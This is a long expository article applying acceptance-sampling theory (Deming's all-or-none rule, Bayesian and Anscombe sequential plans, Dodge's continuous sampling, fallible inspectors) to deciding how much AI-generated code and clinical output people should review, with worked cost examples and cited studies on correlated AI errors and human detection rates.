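Vander Wiel and Vardeman also gave examples in which the best policy is neither all nor none. Some have a different cost structure. Suppose a team can do its first 300 checks of the week for $30 each but has to pay $60 for each one after that, in overtime. If an unread change causes an average loss of $40, the team should read exactly 300. In the other examples, inspections are informative, meaning that what the reviewer finds in one item changes the odds for the next. Acceptance sampling depends on this second exception, which can be worth a lot of money.

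### Two kinds of batch

In this invented example, a team receives batches of 100 items. Checking an item costs $1 and an escaped defect costs $25, so the break-even defect rate is 4%. Nine-tenths of the batches come from a process that is working properly, and 0.1% of their items are defective. In the other tenth of batches, something has gone wrong and 30% of the items are defective. The team can't tell the two kinds of batch apart without checking.

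The average defect rate is 3.09%, below the break-even rate, so Deming's rule for a steady process would be to check nothing. That would cost an average of $77.25 a batch, compared with $100 for full review.

Now suppose the team checks ten items from each batch, and checks the other 90 only if at least one of the ten is defective. In a good batch, the ten checks cost $10. About once in a hundred times, the team finds a stray defect and checks the rest with little benefit, which adds about 90 cents on average. Escaped defects add a little over $2, for a total of about $13. In a bad batch, the chance that all ten items are good is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so the team nearly always checks everything. Each miss costs $675 in escaped defects, which brings the average for a bad batch to about $117. Over all batches, the plan costs an average of $23.46 per batch.

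| | Nine batches at 0.1%, one at 30% | Every batch at 3.09% |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $77.25 | $77.25 |
| Check everything | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Check ten, then the rest if any is defective | $23.46 | $85.04 |
| Expected defect rate in the rest after a clean ten | 0.2% | 3.09% |
| Expected defect rate in the rest after one or more defects | 27% | 3.09% |

The last column has the same average defect rate, but every item has the same 3.09% chance of being defective. The sampling plan costs about $85 in this case, more than checking nothing, as Mood's theorem implies. In the other column, the expected defect rate in the remainder is 0.2% after a clean sample, below the 4% break-even rate, and 27% after a sample with at least one defect, above it.

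Deming said that if every batch arrived with a label giving its defect rate, a buyer could apply the all-or-none rule batch by batch. The team would then check only the bad batches and pay $12.25 on average. The ten checks estimate the defect rate imperfectly and add about $11 to that cost.

Deming criticized plans of this kind, citing a large company that rejected a supplier's whole batch if one sampled part was defective. He called the rule outdated and ineffective. He was right for a steady process, but in the two-kinds example nearly the same rule cuts the cost by 70%. He made an exception for processes so erratic that their batches swing widely across the break-even rate, and admitted that samples and remainders are then correlated. But he called that condition intolerable and wanted the buyer and supplier to end it as soon as they could.

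### How different the batches have to be

*Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs*, a University of Copenhagen report from the 1960s, covers the general case of two defect rates. Sampling can be the cheapest policy only if the break-even rate lies between them. If both rates are below it, the buyer should accept everything. If there is only one rate, sampling is never the cheapest policy.

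Sampling can still cost more than it saves when batches' defect rates lie on opposite sides of the break-even rate. If nine batches in ten had a defect rate of 2% and the tenth had 5%, checking nothing would cost $57.50 a batch and the ten-item plan about $68. A sample of ten can hardly distinguish 2% from 5%, and even knowing for certain which kind each batch was would save only $2.50 a batch. Sampling saves money in the two-kinds example because the bad batches have a very high defect rate.

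Experts disagreed about how often defects in real processes are independent. Deming wrote that they almost always are when a process is in fairly good control. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, reported that most of the batch records he had seen varied more than independent defects would produce, because the underlying defect rate changed from batch to batch. There were also *outliers*, the batches that a factory makes after a process has gone wrong and before anyone notices. Hald, who was writing about producers that inspect their own output, agreed with Deming that without outliers, the producer in one of Dodge and Romig's two models should accept every batch without inspection. He regarded the cost of sampling as a payment for protection against outliers.

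Deming's and Hald's advice therefore suits different factories, and the two were not disputing the mathematics. Deming's is for a factory that watches its process closely enough to catch the outliers at the source, while Hald's is for one that will sometimes ship a terrible batch without knowing it.

Hald also found that the exact sample size matters less than choosing the right model of how batches vary. In the two-kinds example, samples of seven to eleven items all cost under $24 a batch, while wrongly assuming a steady 3.09% defect rate and checking nothing costs more than three times as much.

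### Do AI mistakes cluster?

Whether reviewers can judge the rest of a batch of AI output from a sample depends on whether mistakes occur independently or in groups. Research from 2025 and 2026 strongly suggests that they occur in groups, both within one model's work and across different models.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, generated 1,050 programs with six coding models, mostly web applications such as online shops and dashboards, and ran security scanners over them. They then measured how consistently the same feature, such as a login form, came with the same flaws. This recurrence score ranged from 31% to 51% across the models. Rewording the request lowered the scores to between 12% and 36%. A manual audit found that about a fifth to a quarter of the scanners' flags were wrong. Still, a reviewer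 who finds a flaw in one login form evidently has a reason to check others.

These repetitions probably come more from the model's own habits than from bad examples in its input. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, describes an experiment that gave six models a piece of insecure code before they wrote their own. Their output contained only 1.0 to 5.5% more vulnerabilities, a difference that could easily be chance. A single flawed file in a project may therefore do little to spread the flaw, although a codebase full of them could have a larger effect.

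Using several models doesn't remove the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a set with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on their errors more often than weak ones did, even when different companies had built them. The mistakes that remain as models improve may therefore be more alike.

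Programs written by different models also tend to fail the same tests. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models in five languages. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests, another fails 20, and their failures are independent, they should have about two failed tests in common. The overlap in the study was far larger than independence would predict. The researchers then had groups of five programs vote on each answer, which raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30%.

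Part of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, an effect that Nogueira and colleagues reduced by analysing ordinary and unusual inputs separately. The cause hardly matters to a reviewer, because a task that every model fails produces a cluster of defects, just as a bad habit does.

In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch decision program. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They asked for 69 programs, kept the 48 that passed a screening test and ran each of them on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.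 Many of the shared failures came from ambiguous or unusually hard parts of the specification.

Majority votes among three of these programs cut the average failure rate from 387 to 131 per million inputs. If the failures had been independent, a trio would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. On these numbers, mixing models is still worthwhile, since more than two-thirds of the trios never failed, but most of the clustering remains.

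Security flaws show a similar overlap. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), the lists of the ten most common weaknesses for each of eight models contained only eleven types in total, though all eight models faced the same test tasks, which were designed to provoke particular weaknesses. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini the same three office tasks. The resulting scripts contained 17 kinds of vulnerability, of which nine appeared in scripts from all three tools and 14 in scripts from at least two. This is weak evidence by itself, because there were only nine scripts and a single AI tool both found and grouped the flaws.

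The pattern extends beyond code. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An AI reviewer that shares the producer's blind spots is also less likely to catch the producer's errors.

### From shared mistakes to uneven batches

None of these experiments measures how much the number of defects varies between batches of ordinary work, and repeated mistakes alone don't make batches uneven. Suppose a model gets every change involving time zones wrong and everything else right. If such changes make up 2% of the team's work and arrive at random, Mood's theorem holds exactly, and the number of defects in a sample gives no information about the number in the remainder.

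The team should still look at the kind of defects it finds. If it reads 100 changes out of a thousand and finds two defects, both involving time zones, it can search the other 900 for time zones and read the 18 or so matches. At the earlier costs of $30 a check and $1,000 an escaped defect, this second step costs about $540 and prevents about $18,000 in losses. The sample is useful because the team didn't know beforehand where the model was weak. Once it knows, it can treat time-zone changes as a separate kind of item with a defect rate of 100%, read all of them, and stop sampling the rest.

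Batches become uneven when the items within each batch are similar. A team might use a model to convert 100 similar web pages to a new format. If the model interprets the instruction correctly, nearly all 100 will be right, but a misinterpretation may cause the same mistake in dozens of them. This is close to the two-kinds example, so it makes sense to check ten pages before deciding about the other 90.

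Shuffling the same items across batches removes this advantage. If the 100,000 items from a thousand of the example's batches are mixed and dealt into new batches of 100, the average defect rate is still 3.09%, but every batch now differs from that average only by chance. A ten-item sample no longer helps predict the rest of its batch, and the cost of the cheapest policy rises from $23.46 a batch back to $77.25. Deming noted that a thorough, constant mixture of two suppliers' parts can be treated as a single steady process under the all-or-none rule, though he considered such mixing the worst thing that could happen to a plant manager. A team that pools the day's output from several models and projects into one review queue does something very similar. Keeping the output sorted by model, instruction and type of task takes little effort and preserves any information a sample could provide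 about the rest.

A team that has fully reviewed some past batches can check from those records whether its batches are uneven enough. With 100 items per batch and an average defect rate of 3.09%, independent defects would give a standard deviation of about 1.7 defects per batch, compared with about 9 in the two-kinds example.

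## Unknown or changing defect rates: sampling in order to learn

To apply the all-or-none rule, a team has to know whether its defect rate is above or below the break-even rate. When it starts using a new coding model, it has no records of that model's work, so it can't know. It can either guess and then read every change or none, or read a sample of changes to find out.

Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, showed what difference this makes. They considered a batch of N items from a process with a steady defect rate p. If a plan leads reviewers to check R items on average, the average cost of the batch is

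N·p·k2 + R·(k1 − p·k2)

Under Deming's rule, a team that knows the defect rate p should set R to either 0 or N, depending on whether the bracket is positive or negative. A team that doesn't know p can still make R depend on it by using the defects found so far to decide how much more to read. Under a good plan, reviewers stop early when p is low and keep going when it is high.

Barlow and Zhang raised the matter against Deming in a 1984 critique of his discussion of acceptance sampling and again in a 1987 Bayesian analysis of the same procedures. In such an analysis, the team starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes its beliefs about p before it checks anything, and updates the prior as it finds defects. It can then calculate whether a sample is worth its cost. *Minimum cost sampling plans using bayesian methods* (Lorenzen, 1985) gives formulas for the cheapest single-sample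 plan under any prior and any cost functions, and a computer program for the simple case in which every item is either acceptable or defective.

### What a sample is worth

In this invented example, the software team receives 1,000 changes from a new model. Reading one still costs $30 and an escaped defect costs $1,000, so the break-even rate is 3%. The team's prior is a *beta distribution*, a standard family of curves for an unknown proportion. Two numbers, a and b, determine the curve, and its average is a/(a + b). After n checks that find s defects, a becomes a + s and b becomes b + n − s.

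The team chooses a = 1 and b = 39, which is roughly the opinion of somebody who has seen 40 similar changes and found one defective. This gives an average defect rate of 2.5%, with a 70% chance that the true rate is below 3% and a 14% chance that it is above 5%.

If the team has to decide immediately, it should read nothing, because 2.5% is below the break-even rate. Reading nothing costs $25,000 on average, against $30,000 for reading everything. Suppose instead that the team reads 100 changes first and then decides about the other 900.

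| Defects in the first 100 | Chance | Estimated rate in the other 900 | Cheaper policy for the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0.7% | Read none |
| 1 | 20% | 1.4% | Read none |
| 2 | 15% | 2.1% | Read none |
| 3 | 11% | 2.9% | Read none |
| 4 or more | 26% | 3.6% or higher | Read all |

The hundred readings cost $3,000 and prevent an average of $2,500 in losses, so the information costs a net $500. The better decision about the other 900 saves about $5,400, which brings the average total cost down from $25,000 to about $20,100. A sample of 80 would cost about $30 less.

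This is consistent with Mood's theorem, which applies when p is already known. Here the team uses the sample to estimate p.

The advantage disappears as the records grow. Suppose the team reads 100 changes in each of ten weeks and finds 12 defects in all. Its estimate is now 1.25%, and the chance that the true rate is above 3% is negligible. Reading another 100 changes would cost $3,000, prevent about $1,250 in losses, and almost certainly not change the decision. Under both the Bayesian calculation and Deming's rule, the team should then read nothing, as long as the model stays the same.

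For large batches, the cheapest sample size n is roughly proportional to √N, where N is the batch size. A sample of n items leaves an uncertainty about p proportional to 1/√n, and the team is likely to choose wrongly only if p lies within about that distance of the break-even rate. The chance of this is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and so is the loss per item when it happens, so the average loss from wrong decisions over the batch is proportional to N/n. The cost of sampling is proportional to n. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, as Hald found for large batches, so a batch four times as large needs only about twice the sample. Hald also noted that for small batches the cheapest plan may be to accept without inspection. With the team's prior and costs, that is true of any batch of eleven changes or fewer, unless the team can use what it learns on later batches.

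The weak point is the prior. A more optimistic team might choose a = 1 and b = 199, for an average defect rate of 0.5%. It would calculate that even perfect knowledge of p would save only $11 on the batch, less than the price of reading one change. It would therefore read nothing and expect to lose $5,000, but if the true rate were 10%, it would lose $100,000. Both teams' arithmetic is right, but the second team never collects the evidence that would correct its opinion. A prior based on records of similar work is worth much more than one based on a vendor's reputation.

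### Deming's rules for unpredictable quality

Deming advised buyers to apply the all-or-none rule even when the defect rate is uncertain, if only a small fraction of batches will fall on the wrong side of the break-even rate, and not far over it. He considered an upward drift in the rate an easy problem. The control charts will show the drift, and the buyer can switch from no inspection to full inspection as the trend reaches the break-even rate.

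The hard case is what he called a state of chaos, in which quality swings widely and unpredictably across the break-even rate. Full inspection is a reasonable response, and its cost is at least predictable. As a cheaper alternative, Deming recommended three rules from Joyce Orsini's 1982 doctoral dissertation at New York University:

- If an escaped defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, inspect everything.
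- If it costs less than 10 times as much, inspect nothing.
- In between, test 200 items from each batch. Accept the rest if all 200 are good, and inspect the rest if any is defective.

These rules need no prior, and Deming thought a buyer in a state of chaos couldn't have one. Once the batches have arrived, the buyer can see how their defect rates were distributed, but a buyer who could predict that distribution for next week's batches would not be in chaos. This is a fair reply to Barlow and Zhang when a supplier's quality changes without a pattern. It is less convincing for a new model whose defect rate is unknown but steady, because even a vague prior, combined with a sample, gives the team a usable estimate.

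Deming also described a sequential plan, published by Francis Anscombe in 1961, and said it comes close to the minimum cost under any circumstances. The inspector tests a first group of 0.375·√(N·k2/k1) items, then further groups of k2/k1 items each. After each group, the inspector stops if the total number of defects found is one less than the number of groups tested. With the software team's costs, the first group has 68 changes and each later group has 33. The team stops after 68 changes if it has found no defects, after 101 if it has found one, after 134 if it has found two, and so on.

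The group size is 33 because, at the break-even rate of 3%, 33 changes contain one defect on average. If the true rate is lower, each group adds less than one defect on average, and the team soon reaches a stopping point. If the rate is well above 3%, defects usually accumulate faster than groups do, and the team reads the whole batch. Chernoff and Ray compared the best plans of this type with the Bayesian optimum, in which the number of clean checks required for each extra defect can vary.

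The next table compares the plans for the batch of 1,000 changes. The last row averages over the team's original prior, with a = 1 and b = 39.

| True defect rate | Read none | Read all | Sample 100, read the rest if 4 or more are defective | Orsini | Anscombe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $30,000 | $3,900 | $11,000 | $3,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $12,300 | $27,900 | $12,000 |
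| 5% | $50,000 | $30,000 | $34,600 | $30,000 | $31,600 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $30,000 | $30,500 | $30,000 | $30,100 |
| Average under the prior | $25,000 | $30,000 | $20,100 | $26,600 | $19,300 |

Orsini's plan is a very safe substitute for full review. With these costs, it never costs more than about $4 a batch above full review, and it costs much less when quality is excellent. But it is too strict for this team. At a steady defect rate of 1%, a third of the break-even rate, a sample of 200 contains at least one defect 87% of the time, so the team usually reads the whole batch even though full review isn't worth its cost at that rate. The plan is better suited to more expensive defects. A sample of 200 has a 50% chance of containing no defects when the defect rate is about 0.35%, which is the break-even rate when an escaped defect costs nearly 300 times as much as a check.

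Anscombe's plan does better in most rows, which supports Deming's claim for it. Deming complained that the plan is a little difficult to apply. He thought the cost of any rule should include the mistakes people make in following it and the time of the statistician they have to call. That was a serious objection on a factory floor in the 1980s, but a software team can have a short script do the counting.

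Another of his objections still applies. Whenever a sample decides what happens to the rest, the amount of inspection varies from batch to batch, and so does the supply of parts that production can use. A production manager who runs short will demand the parts, inspected or not, and the plan will break down. Under the sample-of-100 plan, the software team reads 100 changes in most weeks but all 1,000 in about one week out of four. If a bad sample comes just before a release, someone will probably argue that it was bad luck and that the team can skip the full review.

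### Dodge's continuous plan

Most of these plans treat each batch as a fresh problem. Harold Dodge's continuous sampling plan of 1943 is for items that arrive one after another, and it uses recent results to decide how much to check next. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the procedure:

1. Check every item until i in a row are good.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items, chosen so that the sample is unbiased.
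3. As soon as one of these is defective, go back to checking every item.

*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Laboratories, calls i the clearing number. With i = 50 and f = 0.1, the software team reads every change until 50 in a row are good, then one in ten until it finds a defect.

To find the share of items checked over the long run, Dodge assumed that each item is defective with the same probability p, independently of the others. With q = 1 − p, it takes an average of (1 − q^i)/(p·q^i) items to get i good ones in a row. The sampling phase then lasts 1/(f·p) items on average, because each item has a chance f of being checked and a chance p of being defective. Reviewers check all the items in the first phase and a fraction f of those in the second. Dividing the items checked in one full cycle by the length of the cycle gives

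share checked = f / (f + (1 − f)·q^i)

| Defect rate | Average length of full review | Average length of sampling | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 changes | 10,000 changes | 10% |
| 2% | 87 changes | 500 changes | 23% |
| 5% | 240 changes | 200 changes | 59% |

Under Dodge's plan, the team checks more as quality gets worse, without having to estimate p. When the defect rate is constant, the plan always costs more than the better of full review and no review, because it amounts to checking a fixed share of changes. At a 5% defect rate, the software team would pay about $38 a change under the plan and $30 for full review. At 0.1%, it would pay about $4 under the plan and $1 for no review.

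The plan can be the best choice when the defect rate shifts. Hryniewicz describes a model that Hillier proposed in 1964, in which a process normally runs at an acceptable rate and then suddenly jumps to an unacceptable one. Suppose the team's model gets 0.1% of 9,000 changes wrong, then 10% of the next 1,000. The vendor then fixes the problem, and the cycle repeats. The average defect rate is 1.09%.

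| Average cost per change | Rate jumps between 0.1% and 10% | Steady rate of 1.09% |
|---|---|---|
| Read none | $10.90 | $10.90 |
| Read all | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Dodge's plan (i = 50, f = 0.1) | about $7.60 | $14.00 |

A team that always knew which period it was in would pay $3.90. Most of the difference between that and $7.60 comes from reading one change in ten during the good periods, when almost nothing is wrong.

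If reviewers read one change in ten, there is a one-in-ten chance that they will see any given defect, so after each jump in the defect rate an average of nine defects escape before the first catch. That average is the same whether the new rate is 10% or 0.5%, but the delay before the first catch averages 100 changes at 10% and 2,000 at 0.5%. If reviewers read one change in fifty, an average of 49 defects escape. A team can therefore choose its sampling fraction according to how many defects it is willing to let through after a jump.

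Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan limits the average share of defects in the output even if the process is not in statistical control. For i = 50 and f = 0.1, Dodge's limit, which assumes a constant defect rate, is about 2.2%, while Lieberman's, which allows the rate to change at any time, is 15%. The 15% comes from a worst case in which every item is defective during sampling and every item is good during full review. On average, nine defects escape before reviewers catch the tenth, and the next 50 good items end the full review, so nine of every 60 items are escaped defects. Hryniewicz cites a description of such a process as the work of an "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. A software vendor's updates are unlikely to follow this pattern, but the 15% shows how much the 2.2% guarantee depends on a stable process.

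Hryniewicz regards the return to full review after a single defect as the plan's weakest point. Even with the defect rate steady at 2%, the software team would go back to reading everything about once in every 600 changes. Dodge and his colleague Torrey proposed two variants in 1951. In the first, reviewers keep sampling after one defect and return to full review only if they find a second within the next k sampled items. This tolerates stray defects but reacts slowly to a sudden deterioration. In the second variant, reviewers therefore also check the four items that follow the first defect, and return to full review at once if any of them is defective. Lieberman and Solomon added further sampling levels in 1955, so that the sampling fraction falls in steps as a good record gets longer.

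A single defect is much stronger evidence that a process has changed when defects are normally very rare. Baudin gives the example of a car-parts supplier that has delivered a million units, 1,000 a day, with three defective. If the process hasn't changed, a day's delivery has only about a 0.3% chance of containing a defect, so Baudin would take one as evidence of a change and inspect everything until confidence returned. The buyer would have a false alarm about once in 330 deliveries, which is tolerable. If reviewers reacted the same way to a coding model that is normally wrong one time in fifty, they would have frequent false alarms.

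### When the model changes

A machine tool usually wears out gradually, but the defect rate of AI output can change overnight if the vendor replaces the model, a colleague rewrites the prompt, or the team starts using the model for a different type of task. Records of earlier output are then a weaker guide to the current defect rate.

A team can allow for this in its prior. Ten weeks of records gave the software team a = 13 and b = 1,027, equivalent to 1,040 past changes. When a new version arrives, the team might decide that the old record is worth only about 80 changes, and use a = 1 and b = 79. The average is still 1.25%, but four defects in the next hundred changes would raise the estimate to 2.8%, compared with 1.5% under the full record. How much to discount the old record is a matter of judgement, but a team that has been through several updates can base it on how much the defect rate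 moved each time.

The team also knows when some changes to the process happen, which Dodge's inspectors usually did not. It can return to full review as soon as it switches models, instead of waiting for the sample to turn up a defect. In the example with jumps to 10%, this saves about $6,000 if the new version is a bad one. If the new version is as good as the old, reading every change until 50 in a row are good wastes about $1,300. Returning to full review immediately therefore saves money on average if at least one new version in five is that bad. The team still needs the routine sample to detect process changes that nobody announces.

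A few successful trials of a new version or prompt are weak evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a new model has a 3% chance of error each time it answers any of the team's old test questions. It will get about 97% of them right on a single run, but five tries at the same question will include at least one mistake 14% of the time.

The error rate on any one try is still 3%, so a reviewer should not take 14% as the share of defective items. A team that runs a new model once through its old test questions gets a fair estimate of the average defect rate on similar questions, but it can't assume the model will always get right every question it passed.

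### What a clean record can establish

A clinic could use a schedule much like the opening of Dodge's plan. In an invented example, an AI prescribes treatment for a minor skin condition, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after the fact, and after that they check a weekly sample.

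A factory inspector's check both catches defects and helps estimate the defect rate, but the middle stage separates these two purposes. A physician who approves a prescription beforehand can stop a wrong one and learn something about the AI's error rate. One who reviews it afterward learns just as much but may be too late to prevent harm. In the earlier example, the team estimated that $3,000 of reading prevented $2,500 in losses, so catching defects recovered most of the sample's cost. Reviewing afterward gives up much of that return so that patients are served faster.

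Suppose the physicians would notice any error and find none in the first 100 cases. An AI with a 3% error rate would make no errors in 100 cases about one time in twenty, so this result is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 3%. It is poor evidence that the rate is below 1%, because an AI with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of the same result. After 500 cases without an error, there would be equally strong evidence that the rate is below about 0.6%.

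For a best guess of the defect rate, Baudin uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every defect rate was equally likely at the start and the first c cases were all clean, the chance that the next case is clean is (c + 1)/(c + 2). That gives an expected defect rate of about 1% after 100 clean cases and 0.2% after 500.

Whether this is enough depends on the costs. If a wrong prescription costs 30 times as much as a physician's check, the break-even rate is 3.3%, and 100 clean cases are enough to justify no longer approving every prescription in advance. If it costs 100 times as much, the break-even rate is 1%, and prior approval should continue until there are about 300 clean cases, which would meet the same standard of evidence. At 1,000 times, even 500 clean cases are too few to decide. The short list of topical treatments helps because it excludes the most dangerous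 prescriptions, which keeps the cost of a mistake down.

The weekly sample has to catch any later deterioration. If it covers one prescription in twenty, an average of 19 wrong ones will go out before a physician sees the first, whatever the error rate. Under Dodge's plan, that first detected error would send every prescription back to a physician for prior approval. A new version of the AI would do the same under the policy of returning to full review at each known change, because the 500 clean cases would have come from the old version.

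## Reviewers who miss defects

The break-even rate k1/k2 is based on the assumption that reviewers catch every defect, as the physicians in the clinic example caught every wrong prescription. Real reviewers miss some defects and object to some good work, and both mistakes make a check less valuable.

The *detection rate*, d, is the share of defective items that a reviewer catches. The *false-alarm rate*, a, is the share of good items that the reviewer rejects. Each false alarm has a cost, c, such as the time a colleague spends defending a correct code change.

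| Decision | Average cost per item |
|---|---|
| Check | k1 + (1 − d)·p·k2 + a·(1 − p)·c |
| Don't check | p·k2 |

A checked item now has three costs: the check itself, the loss if it is defective and the reviewer misses it, and the cost of a false alarm if it is good. Checking is cheaper when k1 + a·(1 − p)·c is less than d·p·k2. Collecting the terms in p gives the new condition for full review:

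p > (k1 + a·c) / (d·k2 + a·c)

With perfect reviewers, d is 1 and a is 0, and the right-hand side is k1/k2 again. For the software team, with a $30 check and a $1,000 escape cost, that gives a break-even rate of 3%. If the team's reviewers instead catch half of all defects and object to one good change in ten, at a cost of $50 per objection, the break-even rate rises to 6.9% (35/505). Missed defects alone would raise it to 6%, and false alarms add the rest. At a 5% defect rate, full review is $20 a change cheaper than no review with perfect reviewers, but almost $10 more expensive with these reviewers.

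The choice is still all or none. If the team checks a random fraction f of the items, the average cost per item is

p·k2 + f·[k1 + a·(1 − p)·c − d·p·k2]

This is still a straight line in f, as long as each reviewer mistake is independent of the others and of how much the reviewers have read. The mistakes can turn a falling line into a rising one.

*The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* distinguishes "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from "erratic" ones, whose performance varies at random. Random variation does not by itself affect the choice between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing. A reviewer who catches 90% of defects on good days and 30% on equally common bad days costs the same on average as one who always catches 60%, unless the bad days come when the queue is longest.

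Missed defects also distort the team's records. Deming had worked on this problem in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972), which set out to measure how strongly inspection results depend on the inspector. If 5% of changes are defective and reviewers catch half of the defects, the records will show 2.5%. This is still the right number for choosing between full review and no review because, without false alarms, review pays when d·p, the recorded rate, is above k1/k2. The team can compare its 2.5% with the original break-even rate of 3% and correctly stop reviewing. If it also raised the break-even rate to 6%, it would count the missed defects twice and might stop reviewing too soon. But the records understate the cost of escaped defects once review stops, which will be $50 a change, not $25.

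### The bank again

The bank calculation assumed that checkers catch every error, although Deming thought they might find only half, or two-thirds at best. Latzko's figure of one error in 1,000 was a limit on the section's accuracy, not a count of errors caught, so the formula has to include the detection rate.

| Share of errors caught | Check every transaction | Check none | Break-even error rate |
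|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 cents | 50 cents | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two-thirds | 42 cents | 50 cents | 1 in 1,333 |
| Half | 50 cents | 50 cents | 1 in 1,000 |

Deming presented the bank as a clear case for full review. Under his own estimates of how many errors checkers find, full review is at or near break-even. If checkers find half of the errors, even a few false alarms make checking the more expensive policy.

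The bank would still be wise to check everything, because its actual error rate may be higher. If it makes two errors in 1,000 transactions, checking none costs $1 a transaction, while using checkers who catch half the errors costs 75 cents, mostly from the errors they miss. Deming's advice was to improve the system, starting with legible figures, lighting and training. For critical work, he trusted only two independent calculations compared by machine.

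### How many AI mistakes people catch

Measured detection rates for errors in AI output are mostly no better than Deming's estimate for bank checkers. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians answered patients' messages using AI-drafted replies, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates's summary reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies that only about twenty took part.

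In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, visibly failed the automated checks in another third, and passed them but contained a hidden defect in the rest. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%.

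Skill made a large difference, though the least and most skilled groups were small. The last column applies each detection rate to the software team's costs and leaves out false alarms.

| Self-rated Python skill | Participants | Hidden defects fixed | Break-even defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% | 7.7% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% | 5.3% |

How often participants used AI agents made no measurable difference. The type of defect mattered even more than skill. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a single detection rate for code review doesn't show how much detection varies by type of defect.

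Participants also judged their own reviews poorly. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. To estimate d, a manager therefore has to test reviewers on items with known defects rather than ask them how sure they are.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

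That last figure leaves out the cases where both were wrong at first, which a reviewer also has to catch. The published counts are enough to calculate the rates for all 736 decisions. The AI was wrong in 92 of them, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, so d was 34%. The AI was right in the other 644, and the physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of those, so a was about 10%.

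Accepting every AI answer would therefore have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians scored by reviewing them. The formula leads to the same conclusion if the physicians' time is free and a wrong answer costs the same whether it comes from a miss or a false alarm (k1 = 0 and c = k2). The break-even rate is then a/(d + a), or 24%, and the AI was wrong only 12.5% of the time. The physicians gained a great deal from the AI's help, but their review of its answers did more harm than good. These were exam-style questions, and a physician with a real patient often knows things that the AI doesn't, which should raise d.

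The physicians were less vigilant when a wrong answer looked well supported. When they judged that none of the cited sources supported it, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they did so in only 8 of 23. Better sourcing also made correct advice easier to accept, so this is partly a side effect of a useful feature. A detection rate measured on obvious mistakes will therefore overstate how often reviewers catch plausible ones.

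Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a survey of voice technology for clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition, a reduction of almost nine-tenths. Misheard words often look wrong on the page, and it probably helped that the errors were so common. According to the survey, omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

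### Rare defects are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew attention to it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later work also found the effect in trained radiologists and security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers miss 40% or more of targets in some experiments where at most one image in ten has a target.

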